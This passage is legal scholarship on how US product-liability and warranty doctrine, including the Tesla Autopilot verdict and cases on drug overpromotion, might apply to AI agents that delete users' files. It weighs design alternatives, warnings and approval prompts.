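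Manufacturers care which test applies because, under the consumer-expectations test, they cannot defend a design with expert evidence that it was a sensible compromise. GM asked the court to abolish the test, or at least to rule it out for every complex product. The court refused, because what matters is how the product failed, and even a complicated machine can fail in a way anyone would recognize as wrong. It described an earlier case about a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. Several hours after a forklift struck the plate, it flew apart and injured a worker. The appeals court in that case imagined a juror thinking, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

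Agent companies would argue that *Soule* sends every agent case to the risk-utility test because a language model is far more obscure than a wheel bracket. They would be right about some losses. A beginner who has an agent build an online shop has no settled expectation of how its database should restrict access, so if a flaw exposes customers' addresses, jurors will need experts. The lost lease from the earlier example is closer to the dockboard. Someone who asks a program to turn receipts into a spreadsheet can assume, without knowing how it spots duplicates, that it won't permanently delete an unrelated document. The user's approval of the deletion makes this less clear, since people also expect a program to do what they have just approved.

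Marketing may affect whether consumers can have expectations at all. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024), a student article that surveys the law of every state, describes a Florida case in which the court found that ordinary consumers had no relevant expectations of their own about a medical device, partly because the manufacturer did not market it to them. A company that advertises its agent to the general public could not give that reason. In Nevada, according to Clune, jurors may consider advertising, warnings and expert evidence together when they decide what a reasonable consumer would have expected.

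### The safer design a plaintiff has to show

The American Law Institute went further than the California court and, in the Restatement Third, dropped consumer expectations as an independent test for design defects. The plaintiff must generally show that the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This shifts to the injured person much of the burden that *Barker* had put on the manufacturer.

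Two law professors, Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, drafted the rule. They explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they based it on Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a person is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. They kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule because they feared that courts attached to strict liability would reject it without reading it.

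The drafters wanted courts to compare a product with a safer version of the same product, and they opposed letting juries decide whether a whole category of products does more harm than good. Under their approach, an agent user could not win by arguing that nobody should sell autonomous agents to beginners. The user would have to name a specific change, such as moving files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, and show that it was affordable and would have saved the lease. Proving this should be easier for software than for loaders, since a plaintiff's expert can often build and run the alternative.

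According to Twerski and Henderson, plaintiffs in the overwhelming majority of US jurisdictions reach a jury only if they have plausible proof of a better design. Clune's survey shows more variation. Sixteen jurisdictions combine risk-utility with a required alternative design, and five states instruct jurors on consumer expectations but also require an alternative. Seven keep the older consumer-expectations test without that requirement. California and three other states divide cases by complexity, as in *Soule*, and most of the rest use some mixture. The accounts differ partly because Twerski and Henderson focus on what judges require before letting a case go to trial, which can differ from what they tell jurors. Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, observes that any national restatement of the common law faces special difficulties because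 fifty separate states make that law.

### The charge of vagueness

Henderson and Twerski think a test based on expectations can justify almost any verdict. In a passage that Clune quotes, they call it "so vague as to be lawless". If a product works as its designers intended and still hurts someone, jurors can say that the accident defied their expectations, even if no change worth its cost would have prevented it. The manufacturer then comes close to insuring its customers. Twerski and Henderson describe this as liability by "the jury's whim".

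Critics also ask whose expectations count, since a test based on what people expect can fail those who most need protection. In a New Hampshire case, a lighter burned a three-year-old, and a pure expectations test would have barred the claim because the danger was obvious to any adult. The state's highest court sent the case back for the jury to weigh risks and benefits instead. The buyer and the user may also be different people. An employer may choose a machine that a less knowledgeable worker must operate, as happened to Barker. With an agent, a small business owner might buy the subscription after watching a demonstration and leave an assistant to approve the deletions.

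Clune replies that the critics are attacking an old version of the test. Courts that keep it now let jurors hear expert evidence, and plaintiffs in those courts almost always offer an alternative design even though they don't have to. Clune, who openly wants to help plaintiffs, argues that requiring an alternative design would bring back the difficulty strict liability was supposed to remove, because the evidence is mostly in the manufacturer's files. The Supreme Court of Nebraska rejected the requirement for a similar reason.

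In an earlier article with Alvin Weinstein, Twerski had thought the test worth keeping if courts could solve the problem of subjectivity. They suggested counting only expectations that people clearly and widely associate with the normal use of a product. The California court's limit in *Soule* is close to that suggestion, and it answers a good part of the objection.

The objection is still strong for agents, because public expectations of them are unsettled. One juror may have seen an agent build a working app in ten minutes, and another may have read about an agent that wiped a database. It's hard to say what both would expect, beyond a few basics, such as that an agent should not destroy things nobody asked it to touch.

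Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the rule, also accept in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that expectations can serve as a separate test when a product malfunctions, and otherwise as a factor in weighing risks and benefits. An agent that destroys a folder while organizing it has arguably malfunctioned, though the company would answer that the agent did what the user approved.

*Ramifications of Denny v. Ford Motor Co* (Ausili, 1999) quotes a Restatement comment under which courts should consider "expectations arising from product portrayal and marketing" when they judge whether an alternative design is reasonable. According to the drafters' notes, such expectations can even decide the outcome. So in states that have abandoned the consumer-expectations test, a claim that an agent needs no supervision could still be evidence that the design should have included more protection.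 The plaintiff would not have to prove that the claim was a promise.

### The Bronco and the roasting pan

New York gives an injured buyer a second route to recovery. In June 1986, Nancy Denny was driving a Ford Bronco II, a small utility vehicle, when a deer walked into the road. She braked hard, the vehicle rolled over, and she was severely injured. The Bronco II had a high centre of gravity, a narrow track and a short wheelbase. Ford said the vehicle needed these features for rough ground, and its engineer testified that he would not recommend it to someone who mainly wanted a passenger car.

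In its marketing manual, however, Ford advised sales staff to mention the vehicle's suitability "for commuting and for suburban and city driving", and predicted that four-wheel drive would appeal to women worried about driving their children in snow. Denny and her husband testified that they had bought the vehicle for the apparent safety of four-wheel drive and had no interest in driving off-road.

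The jury decided that the Bronco II was not defective under the risk-utility test but that Ford had breached the implied warranty. According to Ausili, the jury set the damages at $3 million and put 60% of the blame on Denny, which left her $1.2 million. In the many states that bar a plaintiff who bears more than half the blame, she would have received nothing.

Ford appealed, arguing that the two findings contradicted each other. The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether state law allowed both. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* (1995), the Court of Appeals held by six votes to one that it did. For strict liability, the jury weighs a product's dangers against its overall advantages. For the warranty, the jury asks only whether the product was minimally safe for its ordinary purpose, and the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that no better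 design was feasible. Jurors could reasonably think that the Bronco II's value off-road outweighed the risk of rollovers, and also that it was unsafe for the daily driving Ford had sold it for.

The majority stressed that the case was unusual, because the two claims usually lead to the same result. Judge Simons, who dissented, accepted that consumer expectations suit commercial sales but said that they have "no place in personal injury litigation" over a product's design. His objection is weaker for software agents, which typically cause the loss of files or money, the kind of loss that sales law handles.

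Three years later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, applied *Denny* to a roasting pan in *Castro v. QVC Network, Inc.* (1998). QVC, a television shopping channel, wanted a large pan for a one-day Thanksgiving promotion in 1993. The manufacturer, T-Fal, had no pan big enough, so its French parent company supplied one without handles that it had designed for other purposes. T-Fal had two small handles added, and QVC advertised the pan as suitable for a 25-pound turkey.

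Loyda Castro bought one and roasted a 20-pound turkey in it. The handles had room for only two fingers of each hand. As she lifted the pan out of the oven, the turkey tipped toward her and she lost control, spilling hot fat that caused second- and third-degree burns on her foot and ankle.

At trial the judge refused to instruct the jury separately on warranty because he thought the two claims were duplicates, and the jury found for the companies. The Second Circuit ordered a new trial on the warranty claim. QVC's presenter had also shown the pan cooking casseroles, cutlets and cookies, so the jury might have found it useful enough overall to pass the risk-utility test but still unsafe for a 25-pound turkey. The companies argued that the pan's only purpose was cooking. The court answered that Ford could just as well have said that the Bronco's only purpose was driving.

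A seller of agents could make the same reply by describing its product as a general tool for computer work. Suppose it advertises one agent both to programmers and to people who want their household papers sorted. A jury could find that letting the agent delete files without confirmation does programmers more good than harm but makes the agent unfit for a beginner's paperwork. The advertising would help establish the agent's ordinary purpose, even if the slogans were too vague to be promises.

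*Denny* and *Castro* don't quite reach that case, though. Ford and QVC marketed their products for a particular use, while a company that calls its agent effortless markets it to a particular kind of user, and that user may have the same use for it as an expert. A beginner and a programmer may both ask an agent to tidy the same folder. The closest support is *Hauter*, where the court found a golf toy unfit for its ordinary purpose because the sellers had marketed it to bad golfers, but that is a California case. A novice would also have to overcome the disclaimers in the terms of service and the doubt about whether sales law covers software subscriptions.

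### Whose costs and savings count

A loader, a pan or an agent can be well designed for most of its users and badly designed for the rest. As an invented example, suppose that a company sells one agent to 90,000 experts and 10,000 novices, and a plaintiff argues that a safer design would list the files and wait for approval before deleting anything. This confirmation step costs each user $10 a year in lost time. It saves each novice $50 a year but each expert only $4, because experts would catch most mistakes anyway.

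| Users counted (invented figures) | Yearly cost of the step | Yearly savings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $860,000 | −$140,000 |
| 90,000 experts | $900,000 | $360,000 | −$540,000 |
| 10,000 novices | $100,000 | $500,000 | +$400,000 |

If the court counts all users, the step costs more than it saves, so an agent without it passes the risk-utility test. If the court counts only novices, the step saves five times what it costs, so leaving it out makes the design defective.

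Marketing can change the result even if the court counts all users. If a campaign with the slogan "no experience needed" brought in another 5,000 novices, the step would cost $1,050,000 a year and save $1,110,000, so the company would fail the test with the same software. On these figures, the result changes once novices make up a little over 13% of users.

The best argument for counting novices separately is again that the seller sought them as customers. Averaging their losses with everyone else's hides how much novices lose, because most users can protect themselves.

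On the other hand, a compulsory step would leave the experts $540,000 a year worse off to make the novices $400,000 better off. If every plaintiff could choose the group of users that best suited the claim, few designs would survive. GM argued similarly in *Soule* that the expectations test leads jurors to look at one consumer and one accident instead of asking whether the product serves all its users fairly. New York's risk-utility factors don't settle the question, because jurors there consider the product's usefulness both to the public and to the individual user.

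Under *Denny*, a court could count all users in the strict-liability claim and still let novices recover for breach of warranty. The company would keep its design and pay for the harm to the customers it had misjudged. Spread across the 100,000 users, the $500,000 a year that the step would have saved novices comes to $5 each, half of what the step would cost them. This result seems fairer than either of the others, provided that the warranty is still enforceable under the terms of service.

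Software also allows a solution that would be awkward for a loader. The company could turn the confirmation step on by default and let experts switch it off. If finding the switch takes each expert $1 worth of time, the experts together lose $90,000 and the novices still gain $400,000. Once a plaintiff can point to this version as the alternative design, an agent with no confirmation step is defective even when the court counts all users, so the court no longer has to choose which group to count.

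A default only partly solves the problem, because novices can use the switch too. If 8,000 of them get tired of the prompts and turn them off, the other 2,000 gain only $80,000 a year in total, which is less than the experts spent finding the switch. The company could also argue that those 8,000 chose the risk. In a small business, the owner might turn the prompts off for everyone and leave an assistant to deal with the consequences.

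The example also depends on novices understanding what they are confirming, and the user who lost the lease did not. If most novices would approve the deletion anyway, the confirmation step saves them much less than $50, and a plaintiff would do better to propose the thirty-day recycle bin. The bin would take some storage, but it would work equally well for experts and novices because neither would have to spot the mistake before the deletion.

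## When advertising weakens a warning: two drug cases

A company that keeps a dangerous command in its agent can still warn users about it. Lovable, for example, warns in its desktop terms that it cannot restore files its software deletes. Courts consider what a warning contains and whether it suits the product's users. In some drug cases, they have also considered whether the company's own advertising made the warning ineffective.

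### Who needs a warning

Warnings inform people of hazards they didn't know about so that they can avoid the product or use it carefully, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). A seller that gives an adequate warning may assume that users will read and follow it. A New Jersey statute, which the state's Supreme Court quoted in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), defines an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent person would have given and that communicates enough about the product's dangers and safe use, given the "ordinary knowledge common to" its intended users. Under this wording, a company that advertises an agent to people who have never written code has to explain a destructive command in terms those people understand.

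Sellers owe no warning about an obvious danger. After a child injured someone's eye with a slingshot from a 7-Eleven, a California appeals court held that the retailer and wholesaler did not have to explain the danger of slingshots. Agent companies could argue that everybody now knows AI makes mistakes. But in *Johnson* the judges asked what users should know about "the particular risk of harm" behind their injuries. Someone can know that an agent might misread a receipt without knowing that a delete command skips the recycle bin.

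The other exception covers trained users. William Keith Johnson was an air-conditioning technician with a year of trade-school training and the highest federal certificate for handling refrigerants. In 2002 he used a torch on pipes containing the refrigerant R-22, which can turn into phosgene, a poisonous gas, when it gets hot. He said exposure to the gas in his work had scarred his lungs, and he sued American Standard, which had made part of the system in 1965, for failing to warn him. He had received a safety data sheet every time he bought R-22 and sometimes read it, but he said he had not understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant.

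The court ruled unanimously for the company. A manufacturer need not warn a "sophisticated user", meaning a member of a trade or profession that generally knows of the danger, and it didn't matter whether Johnson knew. A manufacturer can't find out which technicians have misread or forgotten their manuals, and people who present themselves as trained claim the knowledge that comes with the training.

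A programmer who loses files to a familiar command would probably fail on this ground. But a novice has claimed no training, and the seller has advertised that none is needed. The exception could still grow, because the court looks at what users should have known at the time of the injury, not when the company made the product. If most people come to understand what agents can do to their files, sellers will have less to explain.

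### The antibiotic

Parke, Davis & Company began selling the antibiotic Chloromycetin in 1949. Doctors soon linked it to aplastic anemia, an often fatal condition in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. In 1952 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let sales continue but required a label warning about blood disorders and the need for blood tests. It also required a notice in the package that doctors should not use the drug for minor infections. The company complied at once and sent a warning letter to 200,000 physicians.

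The company also kept promoting the drug. Its 600 or 700 salesmen visited doctors across the United States, and several doctors later testified that these men had praised Chloromycetin and played down its dangers. The company's president told the salesmen there was "no valid scientific proof" that the drug caused the anemia, and the company instructed them to pass this on. By 1961 Chloromycetin brought in $68 million of the company's $190 million in sales. The plaintiff's experts thought the drug suitable for only a few serious infections, which could not have produced sales that large.

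One of the patients, Carney Love, developed aplastic anemia after her doctor, John Wolf, prescribed Chloromycetin in 1958 for a sore gum and later for bronchitis. He prescribed 96 capsules in all without testing her blood. A jury awarded her $334,046 against Wolf and Parke, Davis. The company answered that it had published warnings to the medical profession an estimated 85 to 90 million times and that Wolf knew the danger. Wolf testified that the salesmen had presented the drug as "not as bad as it had appeared in 1952", and that this had partly influenced him.

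In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), the California Court of Appeal threw out the award because of flagrant misconduct by Love's lawyer, but refused to let Parke, Davis out of the retrial. The court held that if overpromotion had induced the doctor to disregard the warnings, the warning was "thereby withdrawn or cancelled". It also thought that some of what the salesmen told doctors might have been literally true without being the whole truth. A second jury also found against the company, and that judgment survived an appeal.

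The state's highest court adopted the same rule in a case with a worse outcome. Phyllis Stevens, a 38-year-old mother of three, had surgery for a chronic lung condition in September 1964 because she hoped to work as a substitute teacher. Her surgeon, A. J. Beland, prescribed Chloromycetin six times by late November to prevent infection. In June 1965 a blood specialist found that her bone marrow had failed. She died of pneumonia on Christmas Day 1965, and her family sued the surgeon and the drug's manufacturer.

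In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1973), the California Supreme Court examined the marketing in detail. The company had handed out calendars and rulers with the drug's name and no warning, bought full-page "reminder" advertisements that left out the side effects, and given no warning in the 1962 edition of the drug reference book doctors used. Its salesmen gave no spoken warnings, though this would have cost nothing extra. The fullest printed warning was a leaflet in the package, but the package went to the pharmacist, and Beland testified that he had no access to the leaflet.

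The court unanimously upheld the finding that Parke, Davis had been negligent. It held that even an adequate warning to doctors can be "eroded or even nullified by overpromotion". Parke, Davis argued that Beland alone was responsible for the death because he knew the risk and prescribed the drug anyway. The court replied that the jurors could disbelieve Beland, who had received visits from salesmen and read journals that carried the advertisements, even though he could not recall any particular information from the company. If he did know the risk, a careless prescription was still foreseeable and even "the desired result", because the company had worked hard to calm doctors' fears. The court also restored the jury's full award of $400,000 against both defendants, because the trial judge had ordered a new trial on damages without giving written reasons.

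Pennsylvania's highest court had already upheld a verdict against Parke, Davis on similar facts in 1971. The Stevens family had to prove negligence, but the California Supreme Court later made such suits easier in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996) by allowing patients to sue drug companies in strict liability for failing to warn of known or knowable risks.

### Advertising to the patient

In *Stevens* the company had to warn only doctors. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker that adequately informs the prescribing doctor owes the patient no separate warning, because the doctor knows both the drug and the patient. In *Perez* the court considered whether the rule still applies when a drug maker advertises to patients.

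Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive made of six capsules that a doctor implants under the skin of the upper arm and that lasts up to five years. The women who sued said Wyeth began a massive advertising campaign in 1991 on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. They said the advertisements praised the product's simplicity and convenience but didn't mention that removal could be painful and leave scars. They cited a study in which a third of women had difficulty with removal and 40% had pain. Two lower courts dismissed the claims of the five women chosen as test cases because Wyeth had warned the doctors.

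The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed by five votes to two. Justice O'Hern, for the majority, listed four reasons for the learned intermediary rule: courts do not want to interfere between doctor and patient, patients used to leave decisions to the doctor, manufacturers had no good way to reach patients, and drug risks are complicated. O'Hern thought that advertising to patients removed all of these except possibly the last. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on reaching patients in 1998, so they had a way to do it. A company that advertises directly to patients must warn them directly, and a doctor's involvement does not automatically excuse it. A jury can divide the blame between the company and the doctor.

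The duty is limited, because courts presume that a company's warning was adequate if the company followed the FDA's rules on advertising and labelling. The majority expected this presumption to resolve nearly every claim unless the company had concealed something.

Justice Pollock, joined by Justice Garibaldi, thought the court had ignored the state's legislature. The 1987 statute measures a drug warning by the prescribing doctor's knowledge, and the committee that reported on it wrote that "the warning is owed to the physician". Pollock also thought Norplant was a bad case for changing the law. It requires minor surgery, and he pointed out that none of the five women had seen any advertising, although several later filed statements about their exposure to it. The majority admitted that Norplant was probably not the best product on which to decide the general question.

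Other courts have not followed *Perez*. In 2012 the Texas Supreme Court unanimously rejected an advertising exception (Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham, 2012, *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine*). The facts did not favor the patient, who had already decided to take the drug before she saw the manufacturer's video. Elliott reported in the Texas Lawbook that the court left room for exceptions in future cases.

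David Dearinger alleged that he had a stroke less than two hours after taking Cialis, a heavily advertised drug for erectile dysfunction. In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2022), the Washington Supreme Court refused his request for an exception and noted that only New Jersey had one. The court reasoned that doctors must by law exercise independent judgment and that patients cannot get Cialis without a prescription. Two medical journal articles suggesting that advertising changes what doctors prescribe did not persuade the judges. Yeary (2022), who writes for a blog that takes the drug companies' side, treats the fact that no other state had adopted the exception in 23 years as a rejection of the idea.

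### A sales page against the terms

Like a software company's terms of service, the Chloromycetin leaflet put the company's most careful language where the person making the decision was unlikely to see it. Base44 and Anthropic tell customers in their terms to check the software's work, yet both advertise agents that run while the customer is away. Someone who let an agent run overnight and lost files could cite *Stevens* to argue that the advertising cancelled the warning.

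This argument covers claims that usually create no liability under contract law. Under *Hauter*, a buyer must show that a promise turned out to be false, and Anthropic's statement that a scheduled task "runs unattended" is true. The salesmen's statements in *Love* may also have been literally true, but they still counted against the company because they encouraged doctors to stop worrying. By the same reasoning, a true statement that users can walk away gives them a reason to ignore an instruction to check.

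An agent's user would find it harder than the patients did to prove that the advertising made a difference. Parke, Davis kept up its campaign for more than a decade, whereas the user may have glanced at one sales page before signing up. The jury in *Stevens* could infer the influence from Beland's exposure to the promotion and from a physician's testimony that it had affected doctors generally. A user's lawyer would want similar evidence, perhaps the company's own research on why customers sign up and how closely they watch the agent afterwards.

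Phyllis Stevens also took no part in the decision that harmed her. A person who approves an agent's deletion makes the decision, like the doctor, and suffers the harm, like the patient, and the jury held the doctor liable too. Under comparative fault, a user who ignored a clear instruction to keep backups would probably bear part of the loss, though less if the company had suggested that nobody needed to watch the agent. The rule in *Stevens* concerns physical harm, so lost files again raise the question of whether data count as property.

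### When there is no expert in between

Before these tools existed, people who wanted custom software usually had to hire a developer, who could be expected to back up a database before changing it. Base44 advertises "no engineers" as a benefit. A company that tells customers they don't need an engineer can't rely on one to catch what those customers miss.

Agent companies could reply that the drug cases involve doctors, who have legal duties and a monopoly on prescribing, and that software has no equivalent. That is a good reason not to apply all of the reasoning in *Perez* to software. But it doesn't help the companies much, because the learned intermediary rule is an exception to the ordinary duty to warn a product's user. The Washington judges kept the exception because a doctor still has to approve every purchase of Cialis. Where nobody stands between the seller and the user, the ordinary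 duty applies, and a novice would not need *Perez*. A less controversial precedent is a 1968 federal decision about a mass polio vaccination clinic, which required the manufacturer to see that the patients themselves were warned because no doctor was weighing the risks for each of them.

The reply works better against *Stevens*, which protected patients from a company's influence on the doctors they trusted. A court might expect adults who read an advertisement for themselves to discount it. But Beland knew of the danger from medical journals and colleagues, and the court still thought promotion could have swayed him. A beginner whose only source of information is the seller seems easier to sway.

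*Perez* could matter more in a small firm where an outside consultant installs the agent and the staff use it. The seller might argue it had warned the consultant. Under New Jersey's approach, a seller that had also advertised to the staff would share responsibility with the consultant, and a jury would set the shares. The seller would also lack Wyeth's main protection, since it has no equivalent of FDA-approved wording.

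### Prompts, and too many of them

A company whose agent asks permission before acting has a better defense than anything in its terms of service. The approval prompt warns the right person just before the harm, whereas Parke, Davis let its salesmen visit doctors without mentioning the drug's risk. If the prompt is clear, a user will struggle to argue that an earlier slogan cancelled the warning.

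Repetition alone won't make a prompt adequate, as the 85 to 90 million warnings in *Love* suggest. A request to approve deleting 38 files describes the action but omits that it can't be undone. General warnings can also reassure people. In research on drug advertising quoted in *Perez*, consumers often took a general warning, such as advice to see a doctor, to mean that their condition was treatable. "AI can make mistakes" might similarly reassure someone who has seen it under a hundred correct answers.

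Too many warnings can also make each one less effective. In *Johnson* the court feared that requiring them everywhere would invite "mass consumer disregard and ultimate contempt for the warning process". Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to tidy a folder and only one is irreversible. If it asks before every step, the user may have clicked "approve" 59 times without consequence before reaching the irreversible one. Experiments are needed to measure how often people approve without reading, but a seller that designs prompts this way should expect it to happen.

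The fear of over-warning is therefore a sound reason to prompt users less often. Reading a file needs no prompt, and neither does moving one if the user can move it back. The company can limit prompts to permanent deletion, overwriting, and anything that leaves the user's control, such as a sent message or a payment. But the fear of over-warning does not excuse putting a warning in the terms of service, where users must find one important sentence among thousands of words.

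### What a beginner would need to read

Johnson's lawyers set out what they thought an adequate warning would have told a technician. It would have covered how the gas forms, that it can kill, how to recognize it by a smell of cut grass or a change in the flame, and what to do, which was to wear breathing protection and stop work. Johnson lost because his trade already knew of the danger, so the court never ruled on the list, but it is a good model for people who don't know. For an agent, the equivalent would be what the command will do, what the user stands to lose, how to spot a mistake and how to avoid the loss. In the example of the lost lease, the prompt could be:

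> This will permanently erase 38 files. They will not go to the recycle bin, and we cannot recover them. The agent chose them because their names are similar to those of newer files, but it has not compared the contents. Please check the list, which includes "Lease signed.pdf". To keep a copy of everything, choose "Move to recycle bin".

The company already has most of this information. The sentence about contents matters most, because the user would otherwise assume that the agent had checked.

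A seller that showed such a prompt would have a strong defence to a claim that it failed to warn, even if its advertising was careless. The user can't read a delete command, but only the user knows which copy of the lease has the signatures, and that is all they need to know to answer the prompt. Other commands are harder to translate. If an agent proposes to drop a table from a shop's database (erase a whole category of its records), the owner may recognize the word "orders" but not know whether the agent has already copied those records elsewhere. The prompt could include that information if the software can check it. If it can't, no wording would let a beginner decide safely, and the company would need to back up the records itself before the command runs.

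## Who pays when users trust a product too much: the Tesla Autopilot verdict

If a novice approves a bad deletion, the company that sold the agent will say the user caused the loss. Tesla made the same argument in *Benavides v. Tesla* about a driver using Autopilot, a set of features that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida assigned about two-thirds of the fault to the driver and the rest to Tesla.

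### The crash

In early 2019, George McGee bought a Tesla Model S because he thought its driving features would help with the drive of about 100 miles between his office in Boca Raton and his home in Key Largo. After dark on April 25, 2019, he was nearly home, on a two-lane road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62, which overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. Then he dropped the phone and reached down for it.

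The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

The facts in the pretrial ruling by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), are unfavorable to both sides. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet the car never braked or warned McGee about any of them. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds at his speed.

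At trial McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. It is less clear what he had trusted it to do. Before trial he said he expected the car to avoid crashes and to stop for a parked vehicle. But he also said he knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that staying in control was his job.

McGee had been careless before. If a driver ignored enough warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of the trip, a shutoff Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He found that he could pull over, put the car in park and then back in drive, and keep using Autopilot. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not restrict his use further.

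### What the jury heard

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum and went to trial against Tesla. They had originally also accused Tesla of negligent misrepresentation, but the jury considered only defective design and failure to warn.

The plaintiffs said the design was defective in three ways. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads its own manual ruled out. It monitored drivers' attention by checking whether their hands were on the wheel, when it could have used a camera. And its emergency braking ignored obstacles outside the car's lane.

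In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that other carmakers were doing little better in 2019. Of more than 70 models with similar features, only one, a Cadillac that allowed hands-free driving, limited them to approved roads. Only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. The motion also argued that no car on sale could have stopped in time at McGee's speed, and that a car that braked for every object beside the road would often brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. According to Tesla, the sensors detected the Tahoe only because the car was collecting data for future features, in a mode that could not operate the brakes.

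These are good answers to the braking claim, but they are weaker on driver monitoring, because Tesla already had a lockout and could have lengthened it with a software change. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day.

The court admitted Tesla's advertising as evidence of what ordinary consumers expected. The plaintiffs had collected many examples before trial. Tesla captioned one commercial with the claim that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It had staged parts of the film, and a car crashed during filming. In September 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car would use radar to detect anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and would brake. The next month he said that Teslas on Autopilot were already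 safer than human drivers. Two days before McGee's crash, he predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety".

Judge Bloom allowed Musk's general statements about Autopilot and excluded those that were plainly about the future or about fully self-driving cars. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers ignored this limit and opened their closing argument with Musk. It also points out that Musk had warned that Autopilot did not respond to stop signs, and that McGee never heard any of the statements at issue.

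That last point would defeat most claims for a broken promise or a false statement. Fred Hauter, the boy hit by the golf ball, had read the safety claim on the Gizmo's box. McGee said only that he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel, and that Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy. But the consumer-expectations test, which Florida uses alongside risk-utility, depends on what ordinary consumers expect. Under Judge Bloom's ruling, advertising could help show that the design was defective even if the driver had never seen the ads. Someone who used a software agent without reading its sales page could make the same argument.

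Tesla replied that the plaintiffs never proved that ordinary consumers had believed Musk, or that his words would lead them to expect features no car had. The first point is a fair criticism, because jurors had to infer from the advertisements themselves how the public would have understood them. The second seems too strong. If a seller says its product can do something no competitor's can, people may reasonably expect it to.

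### The warnings

Tesla's warnings were much more prominent than a clause in a software company's terms. Drivers had to turn on automatic steering from a menu while parked, and each time they used it afterward, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Tesla counted one audible and four visual alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash. The most relevant one, shown 66 seconds before impact, warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The car showed no more alerts until Autopilot shut itself off less than two seconds before impact.

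Tesla said in the touchscreen manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads and needed a fully attentive driver. McGee admitted he had never read it. Florida courts have held that a badly written warning can't be the cause of an accident if the user didn't read it, and Tesla argued that this defeated the claim.

The rule makes sense when the complaint is about a warning's wording, but less so when the complaint is that the seller put the warning somewhere people don't look, or told them elsewhere that they had little to worry about. Phyllis Stevens's family won partly because the company had printed its fullest warning about Chloromycetin in a leaflet that her surgeon never saw. A user who clicked past an agent's terms without reading them would face Tesla's argument, at least in Florida, and would do better to rely on what the approval prompt left out.

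### Foreseeable carelessness

Tesla said throughout that McGee had misused the car. It cited a Florida decision that a manufacturer isn't responsible for "every possible, creative misuse that consumers can conceive". But Florida, like California, judges a product in reasonably foreseeable use, so ignoring the manual does not defeat a claim if the maker could see it coming. (The EU's product liability rules also take foreseeable use into account.)

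Tesla could foresee this. It said in its own motion that its engineers, while developing Autopilot, had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use the system on roads it wasn't meant for. The company introduced the lockout in August 2016 for that reason. Tesla offered this as evidence of care, and it is, but it also makes McGee's inattention very hard to call unforeseeable. The commercial made inattention foreseeable too, since a company that describes the driver as a legal formality can expect some drivers to stop paying attention.

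McGee's strikeouts are the part of the case most relevant to software agents. A company that runs an agent can record how long each user takes to answer a permission prompt. If a customer has approved 400 prompts in a row, most of them within a second, the company has reason to know that its prompts aren't protecting that customer. If it does nothing, the customer's lawyer could use those records the way the plaintiffs used the strikeouts.

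Tesla's more serious argument was about causation, since even a foreseeable mistake can be the only legal cause of an accident. McGee's hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds, and his foot was on the accelerator. He had braked for that sign himself dozens of times. Both of the plaintiffs' main experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Tesla compared the case to one in which a court blamed a plane crash on the pilot's careless checks and held that the aircraft's design was not a cause.

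An accident can have more than one cause, though, so jurors could believe everything McGee admitted and still partly blame Tesla. They might have reasoned that a driver who has to steer cannot look at the floor for long, and that McGee took the risk because the car was steering for him. Similarly, the California court held that the careless prescription by Stevens's surgeon did not excuse a drug company that had made such prescriptions more likely.

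### Dividing the loss

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

Under Florida's comparative-fault rules, Tesla owes only its own share:

- 33% of $129 million is $42.57 million.
- The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, and these did not shrink with Tesla's share.
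- Together they come to $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million.

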